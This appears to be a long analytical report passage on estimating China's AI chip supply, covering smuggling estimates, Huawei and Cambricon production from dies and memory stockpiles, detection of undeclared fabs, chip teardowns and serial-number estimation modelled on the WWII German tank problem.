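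ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree mainly about which chips smugglers bought in 2025. ChinaTalk's figures average 1.4 H100e per chip, and Epoch AI's average 1.7. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100e and all the other chips were H100s or H200s, B200s made up about 30% of ChinaTalk's total and nearly half of Epoch AI's. The Financial Times and the Supermicro indictment both support a large share of B200s.

Evidence from outside this group of sources is scarce. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that a former OpenAI researcher examined the published parameters of leading Chinese models and found signs that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. This suggests the developers had access to the chips, but they could have rented them in Malaysia, and it doesn't show how many chips there were. Trade records measure quantities. The server trade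 gap between Malaysia and China is consistent with about 90,000 smuggled chips, while the shipments that C4ADS (2026) traced individually would hold only about 520.

### Testing the 1.5-gigawatt figure

The research firm SemiAnalysis has published a much higher estimate. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not including the H20 and other chips made for China. The figure comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Patel and colleagues don't publish a chip count or the mix of chip types, so converting their figure to a number of chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses.

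Tom's Hardware counted only the chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for an H200 and 1,000 watts for a B200. But 1.5 gigawatts could also mean the total power of the chips' data centres, including processors, networking and cooling. Grunewald's figure of 100 megawatts for Supermicro's roughly 80,000 chips works out to 1,250 watts per chip. The last row of the table assumes 2,000 watts per Blackwell chip in large racks.

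| What the 1.5 GW measures | Watts per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s, chip power only | 700 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| B200s, chip power only | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| Half H200s and half B200s, data-centre power | 1,250 | 1.2 million | 2.1 million |
| Blackwell racks, data-centre power | 2,000 | 750,000 | 1.9 million |

The figure in every row is above 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's interval. The SemiAnalysis figure would fall inside the interval only if it measured data-centre power and nearly all the chips were H100s and H200s. The second condition conflicts with the evidence that smugglers have moved many B200s.

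Some of the difference arises because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. To get from 660,000 to 1.9 million H100e by mid-November 2026, smugglers would have had to move chips about three times as fast as in 2025. That is possible, because world computing capacity was growing about 2.6-fold a year, but the arrests of 2026 should have slowed the smugglers.

SemiAnalysis later published some of its evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Much of that gap could come from servers routed through other countries, legally or not, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The stronger evidence is that servers shipped to China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. The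 paper estimates that this trade is worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

If all of that money was spent on eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, it bought 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's median for all of 2025, which suggests that smuggling has increased. But at 1,250 watts per chip, those servers would need only about 0.28 gigawatts, less than a fifth of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on shipments that SemiAnalysis tracks through private sources, including re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. SemiAnalysis also claims that the Commerce Department shares its estimate, but Thomas notes in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang's Exit* that it gave no evidence.

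## How are chips made by an uncooperative state estimated?

Nvidia's published revenue includes chips that are later smuggled into China. Chips that China makes itself may leave no such record, and they are probably the largest part of its supply. Subtracting ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, smuggling and rented capacity from its spring 2026 total of 2.8 million H100e leaves roughly 1 million H100e of domestic production.

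Huawei makes about half of China's AI chips but publishes no unit sales, so analysts estimate its output from its supply of logic dies and memory and from its packaging losses.

### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one large logic die, and the 910C, which has two. Some of these dies came from TSMC, although the US has barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC die inside a 910B. According to a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Chinese design firm Sophgo had ordered nearly three million dies as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the dies cost roughly $500 million.

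TSMC must have known how many dies it sold to Sophgo, but its records didn't show that the dies were going to Huawei. An inspector reading those records in 2023 would have seen an ordinary order from a small Chinese firm. Once outsiders knew about the diversion, the number of dies became one of the most reliable figures in the supply-chain data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts it at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

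A store of finished dies like this is called a die bank. A company can use it to keep making chips after its supplier cuts it off, so the number of chips finished in a year may be a poor measure of how many dies its factories made that year.

Huawei's other supplier is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Another SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone processors take up much of that capacity. In the article's baseline scenario, Ascend dies need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

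SMIC doesn't publish its yield. Epoch AI offers an illustration in which a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm² yields 70%, which implies a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² die. At the same defect density, the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 mm², would yield about 18%. Roughly 80 of them fit on a wafer, so about 14 would work. The number of good dies per year then depends on two quantities that outsiders have to guess:

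| Wafers a month for Ascend | 18% yield | 30% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 million | 1.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 10,000 | 1.7 million | 2.9 million | 4.8 million |
| 20,000 | 3.5 million | 5.8 million | 9.6 million |

The highest figure is eleven times the lowest. The table also helps catch mistakes in the sources. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of Ascend dies per month, but 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million dies of this size, before subtracting defective ones. They probably meant millions per year.

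SMIC's contribution may not have mattered before 2026. By SemiAnalysis' count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which together contain about two million dies. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies, fewer than TSMC supplied. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in these chips (*China's AI Chip Deficit*). Patel and colleagues disagree, and count dies from both SMIC and TSMC.

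Some evidence suggests that SMIC's capacity is tight. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's output to put Huawei's orders first. That is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' view that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck, although the government might also have been rationing because phone makers and other AI chip designers were competing for the same production lines.

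### The memory stockpile

China made very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before 2026, so Huawei relied on foreign stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China received 13 million of them, including 11.4 million from Samsung. They estimate that Samsung supplied seven million of its stacks between 2 December 2024, when the US announced export controls, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance.

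Epoch AI keeps a ledger of this stockpile to estimate how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026. A 910B uses four of these 16 GB stacks and a 910C uses eight:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it finished about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. A fifth of the chips failed in packaging, so Huawei used 7.6 million stacks.
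4. The 2.8 million stacks left over are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.

The final figure is the difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in the inputs change it a lot. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips. If it received 90%, the remainder would be enough for 410,000. Changing the packaging yield to 70% or 90% gives the same two results.

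Epoch AI also counts memory smuggled in during 2025. Two distributors of Samsung memory publish monthly revenue, and analysts suspect that sudden jumps came from restricted HBM. Epoch AI treats the excess over normal revenue as smuggling and divides it by $15 per gigabyte, so each $100 million of excess implies enough memory for 52,000 910Cs, before losses. By this method, smuggling preserved about 150,000 chips' worth of the stockpile. Epoch AI calls the method speculative, and a distributor's revenue could also jump because it won an ordinary customer.

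### Which input limited 2025?

These figures are enough for a rough ceiling on Huawei's output in 2025. Suppose SMIC gave Ascend 10,000 wafers a month at an 18% yield, that all the 2024 chips used TSMC dies, and that a fifth of packages failed:

| Input | Supply for 2025 | Maximum number of 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies left from 2024 | 2.2 million | 0.9 million |
| New SMIC dies | 1.7 million | 0.7 million |
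| All logic dies | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 10.4 million stacks | 1.0 million |

Memory limits production more than logic does, to about one million chips, or slightly more with smuggled HBM. That fits Patel and colleagues' conclusion that Huawei had more dies than it could pair with memory. They estimate that logic alone would have allowed 1.2 to 1.5 million chips. But if SMIC had made no usable dies, logic would have been the tighter limit, at 0.9 million.

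These estimates account for packaging only as a loss of chips. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI regards packaging as a strength of China's industry. But none of the estimates includes how many Ascends those firms could package in a year, so a shortage of packaging capacity could have gone unnoticed.

SemiAnalysis' count of 805,000 is below every plausible ceiling. Epoch AI's ledger implies that Huawei may have held back some memory for 2026, whereas Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory stacks to run out by the end of 2025.

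### From 200,000 to 812,000

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*. Epoch AI cites much higher figures from SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein, and its own best estimate is 800,000. The research firm IDC put Huawei's shipments for the year at about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

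| Source | 910B | 910C | Total Ascends | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | up to 160,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 570,000 |
| IDC | not given | not given | 812,000 | unknown |

The H100e column uses assumed values of 0.32 H100s per 910B and 0.8 per 910C. Bernstein and SemiAnalysis differ by 15% in the number of chips but by about 45% in computing capacity, because they disagree about the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. Bloomberg's figure of about 300,000 910Cs is closer to Bernstein's. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because SemiAnalysis's work is far more detailed, while the media report the other estimates without their methods.

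The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips and SemiAnalysis' count of 805,000 could both be right if the department counted only chips with SMIC dies, including those with imported memory. Making 200,000 910Cs with SMIC dies would have taken about 2,900 SMIC wafers a month, or about 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. The other 605,000 chips in SemiAnalysis' count would have used about 1.3 million TSMC dies, well within the 2.2 million that remained. Epoch AI suggests that the department's figure might cover only chips made entirely in China, but that would give a number well below 200,000, since China had almost no HBM of its own in 2025.

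Kessler's reported words don't support this reading. He spoke of what Huawei could make, and *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports that he compared its production capacity with demand. Patel and colleagues think the 200,000 figure is wrong. The department's figure may also differ from others because it was a forecast made in June and they counted later, or because the department knew less about the die bank and the memory stockpile.

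Estimators also introduce errors when they cite each other. McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of a memory shortage. SemiAnalysis published a range of 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026, when it expected Huawei to have only Chinese HBM. McGuire then modeled 800,000 chips for 2025 as an aggressive scenario, double what he took to be the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. His main argument still holds, because even 800,000 910Cs would have had only about 5% of the computing power that Nvidia produced. But under an agreement that capped China's chips, a twofold error in estimating domestic output could change the conclusion about whether China was complying.

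IDC's number is close to SemiAnalysis', but the two may cover different products. IDC counted 1.65 million cards from all Chinese vendors, which it put at 41% of the market, so the whole market was about four million cards. Subtracting the Chinese cards and AMD's 160,000 leaves more than two million, presumably nearly all Nvidia's. Yet Epoch AI's estimates of H20 sales and smuggled chips for 2025 total only about 0.8 million. IDC therefore probably includes cheaper cards, and some of the 812,000 it attributes to Huawei may be less powerful than a 910B. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, estimates that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 0.9 million in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million.

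Policymakers also use estimates in arguments about export policy. When the White House approved H200 sales in December 2025, it reportedly considered an official estimate that Huawei's 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026. In a letter questioning the sales, the House Select Committee on the CCP doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all". American officials' figures for consecutive years differed by at least a factor of ten.

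### Cambricon's accounts

According to its annual report, Cambricon made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. To find how many of these were AI chips for data centres, Epoch AI removes the small processors that Cambricon sells for use in devices:

*3.39 million yuan of device-chip revenue ÷ 471 yuan per chip ≈ 7,200 chips*

*117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 AI chips sold*

The price of 471 yuan comes from the previous year's accounts, so it could be out of date. If the true price was half or double that, the count of AI chips would be about 103,000 or 114,000, an error of a few per cent. The accounts also show about 10,000 more units made than sold, information about unsold stock that outsiders rarely have.

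Converting the count to H100e is less certain because published specifications for Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, vary. Epoch AI uses 0.26 H100e per chip, which gives about 29,000 H100e for the year. IDC's figure for Cambricon, 116,000, is close to the count from the accounts but even closer to the total that includes device chips, and IDC may have taken it from the annual report.

SMIC also makes Cambricon's dies. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon aims for 500,000 units in 2026, so it will compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and China's scarce HBM. Any memory Cambricon obtains reduces the number of Ascends Huawei can make, so a good count of Cambricon's chips also improves the estimate for Huawei.

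### Huawei's output in 2026

For 2026 Epoch AI estimates the memory supply for each Ascend model separately:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR, a slower and cheaper memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
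| **Total** | | **1.5 million** |

Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. The chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, against an estimated 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, the share is at most 6%. DIGITIMES forecasts that Huawei will ship more than half of the 2.12 million Chinese accelerators, or more than 1.06 million, which is consistent with the 1.5 million figure.

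About a third of the 1.5 million chips contain foreign memory, and these account for about 44% of the computing capacity because the 910C is faster than the 950 series. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028, when it would reach about 1 million H100 equivalents a year.

The forecast for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve gives 360,000 wafers for the year, but CXMT would reach that rate only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. If the increase is steady, only about 100,000 wafers would end up in chips finished in 2026. Epoch AI notes that accounting for the gradual increase and the five-month delay cuts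 its estimate of Huawei's output from domestic HBM by a factor of four.

In its 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP doubts even the lower figure. It says that CXMT has not reached mass production of HBM and that China has almost no domestic supply. If so, most of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would drop out of the forecast, though Huawei's total would fall by only about a sixth.

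Memory supply will also become a less reliable guide to chip production as it grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as CXMT and XMC can supply to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. If SMIC's wafers or packaging ran short before memory did, Epoch AI's HBM-based figures would be only upper limits on the number of chips made.

### Looking for undeclared factories

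All these estimates start from factories that outsiders know about. If a state built one in secret, the evidence would have to come from the equipment and other supplies the factory needs. McGuire (2025) argued in November testimony to Congress that no one can make advanced chips without equipment from the United States and its allies. As long as that holds, every advanced factory in China, including any secret one, has foreign suppliers whose records might reveal it.

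China spent $38 billion on equipment and services from the main foreign toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The most useful tools to count are lithography machines, which print the circuits. SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet machines made by the Dutch company ASML, because the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet type has never been available to China. If a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, and a 7 nm wafer needs 40 exposures, one machine can support about 2,900 wafers a month. SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month would then need about 16 machines. If customers in China had bought 30 suitable machines and inspectors could find only 16, the missing 14 could support another 40,000 wafers a month.

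The machines that can print AI chips also print older chips. China's share of ASML's deep-ultraviolet sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, mostly through purchases that export rules allowed. Patel and colleagues point out that one widely sold model can make 7 nm chips. Counting every capable machine in China would therefore give a very high ceiling on AI chips, because most of those machines are making other chips.

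Purchases by a single company can be more informative. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after spending effectively nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. A company that designs chips and has SMIC make them doesn't need that much equipment. Patel and colleagues conclude that Huawei owns and runs a network of factories through related companies, and cite reporting that these could together out-produce SMIC in 2026. The spending doesn't show how many Ascend chips the factories will make.

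Sellers' records can also give the wrong destination. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony from July 2026, describes a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, over illegally transshipped chipmaking equipment. American officials can rarely check where a tool is now. Visits need advance Chinese permission, take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted, according to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

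A manufacturer's service records could fill part of that gap. Advanced tools need spare parts, software updates and visiting engineers, so the records could show that a machine is running, and where. But they don't include work done without the manufacturer. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand components and engineers from other companies.

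Materials are a better measure of current activity, because a factory uses chemicals and gases for every wafer and must keep buying them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC and CXMT still received significant amounts of chemicals and materials that only foreign companies make. If a supplier's deliveries were enough for 60,000 wafers a month and the declared factories made 45,000, inspectors would have reason to ask about the difference. Stockpiling could explain the gap, so they would need to follow deliveries for several years.

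Satellite images can show a large new building with the power supply and cooling that a chip factory needs, but not which chips it makes. They are least useful when a company converts an existing factory. Reuters reported that the Chinese chipmaker Huali was preparing a 7 nm line inside its Shanghai plant, with suppliers that remain unidentified. Such a conversion may change little that a satellite can see. The report came from people who knew about the project, and such sources may be the only early warning.

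### As China makes its own tools

The evidence from foreign suppliers will weaken as Chinese toolmakers improve. Naura and AMEC already supply etching and deposition machines to more advanced production lines, though the House Select Committee on the CCP judges that Chinese suppliers still lag in most of the tool categories needed for frontier chips. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that SemiAnalysis links to Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion. In March 2026 Naura presented a machine for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies directly by their copper contacts.

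Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, so foreign sales of these machines will probably remain useful evidence for longer than other foreign supply data. But machines already in China can work for many years, and their owners can move them to another building without creating a new sales record.

Some equipment leaves little evidence even today. American rules don't control most hybrid bonding machines, so there are no export licences to count. Besi, the leading maker of one type, reports its revenue from China, which rose from about 27% of its sales in early 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. EV Group, which makes another important type, publishes no accounts.

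### Making output harder to estimate

Huawei's recent choices, even if made for ordinary commercial reasons, show how much a state could distort these estimates. The clearest case is the 950PR, which uses LPDDR memory, so an estimate that counted only HBM would have missed half of Huawei's 2026 output.

Changes in die size also affect the estimate. Huawei replaced the 910C's two 665 mm² dies with two of about 400 mm² in the 950 series, probably to improve yield. At the defect density used above, the yield per die rises from 18% to 35%, and more dies fit on each wafer, so a wafer gives about 50 good dies instead of 14. An estimator who knew SMIC's wafer output exactly but used the old die size would undercount chips by a factor of 3.5. The error in H100e would be smaller, about a factor of two, because each new chip is slower than a 910C.

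A state that wanted to hide its output could make AI dies on the same lines as phone processors. It could spread the work over many factories, including some converted from older production, stockpile dies and memory before an agreement began, and buy materials years in advance. Each step would raise costs or reduce efficiency, and a stockpile of dies would eventually run out, but together the steps would leave outsiders with few quantities to check against each other.

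False information could also raise an estimate. A government might exaggerate its output to persuade others that export controls had failed, or to start an agreement with a higher allowance. In the same week as Kessler's 200,000 estimate, Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive saying the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements in AI chips.

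## What can teardowns and serial numbers prove?

A government can exaggerate its output or hide a factory, but it has little control over chips that its companies have already sold. A laboratory can buy one, take it apart and find out who made it. If the maker assigned serial numbers in order, an analyst who collects enough of them may be able to estimate how many chips it produced. Allied analysts estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War.

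### Inside the package

A teardown starts with the numbers on the outside of the package, which usually include a part number and a date code. A common date format gives the year and week, so 2438 would mean the 38th week of 2024. Technicians then X-ray the package to locate the dies, open it, and grind or etch the silicon away layer by layer. Many dies have a name or number in one of their layers, and technicians can measure the transistors and wiring with an electron microscope.

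TechInsights is a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells its findings. Its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies the processor in an older Huawei card as the Hi1980, made with N7+, one of TSMC's 7 nm processes. This kind of analysis also estimates what the die cost to make, which an estimator needs when a chip has no market price.

A single measurement rarely identifies a process. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner published measurements of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on a process called N+3. The chip's narrowest metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, is 32.5 nm, about 10% tighter than in Intel processors made on the far more advanced 18A process. But N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors than 18A into the same area, according to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Ahmad and Wagner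 put N+3's density on par with that of TSMC's N6, a late version of 7 nm.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Die markings and layout | The chip design | Who made the die |
| Transistor and wire dimensions | The process, and usually the manufacturer | Who ordered the die |
| Date code on the package | When the factory finished the package | How old the dies inside are |
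| Memory dies | The memory's maker and generation | How the memory reached the buyer |
| Die area | How many dies fit on a wafer | How many of them work |

A chip from a production run of a thousand would give the same readings as one from a run of a million.

### Who made the dies in Huawei's Ascends?

Until October 2024, most analysts assumed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the 910B's die with those of the original 910, which TSMC made. The 910B had fewer cores and differed in other ways, which seemed to fit a change of manufacturer, though a designer can also change a chip's layout without changing factories.

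TechInsights then bought one of Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 cards, ground down the processor and traced it to TSMC. Bloomberg (2024) broke the news from unnamed people who knew about the teardown. heise online's *Surprise* set out three possible explanations:

- Huawei was using dies that it had bought before American restrictions cut off its supply in September 2020.
- TSMC was still making dies for Huawei, either directly or through another company.
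- SMIC had copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected.

Both companies said they had done no business with each other since September 2020. Huawei also denied launching the 910B. The first explanation was plausible, because a laptop Huawei released in late 2023 contained a processor TSMC had made in 2020.

One specimen couldn't settle the question, but TSMC used its order records to match the die to chips ordered by Sophgo, and suspended shipments to the firm. As heise online had pointed out, TSMC would have recognised the original 910, so a disguised order needed an extensive redesign. The changes that had seemed to point to SMIC would also have helped Huawei order from TSMC unnoticed.

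The finding changed production estimates by attributing to TSMC dies that had been counted as SMIC's. At 14 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 7,400 wafers a month for two years to make all of the roughly 2.5 million dies that Huawei used for the Ascends of 2024 and 2025, but none if TSMC made them all. DIGITIMES reported within days that the teardown cast doubt on SMIC's capabilities.

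TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had examined the newer 910C, but it released the results only to subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that multiple samples contained TSMC dies, parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, and an older type of HBM. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one from the 2024 teardown, not a newer product. That fits the view that Huawei was drawing on its stockpile, though TSMC had an obvious interest in giving that answer.

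The 910C teardown doesn't resolve the dispute between McGuire and Patel and colleagues over whether SMIC made any of the dies in these chips. If *n* chips picked at random all contain TSMC dies, the most that SMIC's share could be, with 95% confidence, is:

*largest plausible SMIC share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

The limit is 45% with five chips, 26% with ten, and still about 10% with thirty. The public reports don't give the number of samples. If TechInsights bought them from one dealer, they may have come from a single batch, and ten chips from one batch provide little more evidence than one chip.

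### What the next teardown could settle

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes from the company's own teardown of the Kirin 9030 that N+3 is not viable for data-centre AI chips, because their much larger dies would have low yields. That is a reasonable inference, but a teardown cannot measure yield, since every chip that reaches a shop has already passed its tests. Low yield also raises costs more than it limits production if a government is willing to pay. At the defect density used earlier, 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's would still work. TechInsights says that China might continue with the process for national pride, even without commercial success.

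No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the Ascend 950, although 950s make up most of the Ascends in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026. A teardown could show whether SMIC made the dies, as Epoch AI mostly expects, and who made the memory. Huawei sells that memory under its own brand names, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), but the layout of the memory dies might identify the factory.

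Huawei also plans to present a new memory design at ISSCC 2027, a chip-design conference. The design joins whole wafers directly, whereas ordinary HBM connects its layers through vertical channels in the silicon. A cross-section would show the difference, so opening one chip could prove that Huawei was using the design. Estimating the design's share of production would take a larger sample, since the same product can contain parts from several suppliers. James reports that the Kirin 9030 comes with Samsung memory and, in some variants, with memory from China's CXMT.

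### Estimating a total from serial numbers

Suppose a factory numbers its chips 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an outsider sees a few of them at random. The highest number seen is a minimum for the total. The usual estimate of the total, N, is a little higher:

*N = m + m/k − 1*

Here *m* is the highest number seen and *k* is how many chips the outsider has seen. There are *m − k* unseen numbers below *m*, so the average gap between seen numbers is (*m − k*)/*k*, or *m/k* − 1, counting the gap below the lowest one. The true total is probably about one average gap above *m*.

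If five chips turn up and the highest serial number is 9,500, the estimated total is 9,500 + 1,900 − 1 = 11,399. The total can't be less than 9,500, and with 95% confidence it is less than about 17,300. If twenty chips turn up and the highest serial number is still 9,500, the estimate falls to 9,974 and the upper limit to about 11,000. The percentage error depends on the number of chips seen and hardly at all on the total, so twenty random chips would give almost the same percentage error for a total of a million as for a total of ten thousand.

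### German tanks

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the best-documented use of this idea. From early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London collected markings from German equipment, beginning with tyres. For tanks, they had about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents such as log books and repair records. The accepted Allied estimate was that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks in total, but the serial numbers implied no more than 14,000.

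After the war, the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry made a check possible:

| Tanks per month | Serial-number estimate | Earlier intelligence estimate | German records | Error of serial-number estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | +39% |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | −10% |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | −4% |

The intelligence estimates were between four and a half and eight times too high. Ruggles and Brodie blame the myth of German invincibility. They add that secret sources could support almost any output figure for a factory, so analysts relied on what seemed reasonable.

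Shortly before D-Day the Allies had only two Panther tanks to study. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre was marked with the number of the mould that made it. The highest mould number on about 20 tyres from one maker was 77. The formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds, and the analysts also estimated 80. They asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, allowed for replacement tyres, and concluded that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, compared with 276 in the records.

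The result was that close partly by luck, because the calculation assumed that the tyre makers were working at full capacity and relied on a guess about replacements. A second calculation, based on the ratio of moulds to tanks for other models, gave a similar answer.

### Where the method went wrong

The formula assumes that the factory used every number. German tank chassis numbers had gaps because each new model started a new block of 100, leaving the rest of the previous block unused. The analysts could see this in their sample, where three-quarters of the Mark II numbers fell in the lower half of their blocks, and they reduced their estimate to allow for the unused numbers. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because they had no gaps, and one or two new tanks were enough to update the total.

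The formula also assumes a random sample. Many of the first tyres examined came from planes shot down over Britain, so nearly 60% of the markings were from aircraft tyres, though these were only about 15% of production. The analysts could correct for this by treating aircraft and truck tyres separately. They did worse with assault guns, which field teams had neglected. Those estimates were 71% too low in 1942 and 62% too low in 1943.

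Analysts can make a similar error when they don't know about a second series of serial numbers. They estimated that Germany had built at least 670 V-2 rockets by mid-September 1944, but the true figure was 1,900. The missing rockets were mostly early test models, which had their own series of numbers and which Germany had never fired at Britain or Belgium. Once only production rockets mattered, the largest error in the four later estimates was 17%, and two of them were exact.

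Counting serial numbers on a part can overstate how many finished products were made. An estimate based on component serial numbers put German production of V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944 at 18,000. Actual production was probably no more than 6,000, because the factories lacked sheet metal for final assembly. Serial numbers on Huawei's logic dies could lead to a similar overestimate of its finished AI chips, since the company probably had more dies than it could match with memory.

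When Ruggles and Brodie compared individual estimates with the official records, every large error was an underestimate. The comparison excludes the V-1, because no reliable total exists for it. Underestimates are the worse error when checking a limit on AI chips, because they would make a state that had broken the limit look compliant.

Germany did try to hide some of this information. After 1940 its tank makers replaced their names with three-letter codes, but Krupp filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped "bqo" in its place. Army inspectors also kept using the same personal stamps, which helped identify factories. A modern state could hide its production much better by giving each chip a random number from a very large range and keeping a private list that matches numbers to production dates. The factory could still trace faulty chips, but the highest number in a sample would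 not reveal how many it had made.

### Who can look up a chip's number?

An Nvidia data-centre GPU has a serial number on its board, which software can also read, and a unique identifier in its silicon. Recent models hold a secret cryptographic key, so a working chip can prove its identity by signing a message. Labels are much easier to fake, as in the alleged sticker-swapping in the Supermicro case. An inspector would be far more likely to notice a dummy by switching on the server and querying its chips than by reading labels.

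Several companies hold the records needed to interpret serial numbers. Nvidia knows which customer bought a board, a server maker knows which boards it put in which server, and TSMC knows which wafers it made for which designer. If investigators gave Nvidia the serial number of a seized chip, Nvidia could probably identify the first buyer, and the investigators could trace the chip from there. For a Huawei chip with a die from SMIC, the records are all in China.

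To use the formula, outsiders would also need to know how the serial numbers are assigned. A serial number can include codes for the factory, product and date, and the count may restart each week. Even if outsiders fully understood Nvidia's system, it wouldn't give them China's total, because Nvidia sells worldwide. If its chips were numbered consecutively, the highest number found in Shenzhen would help estimate Nvidia's global output, which is easier to estimate from its revenue. The formula suits Huawei better, because Huawei sells most of its chips in China and they are the hardest for outsiders to count.

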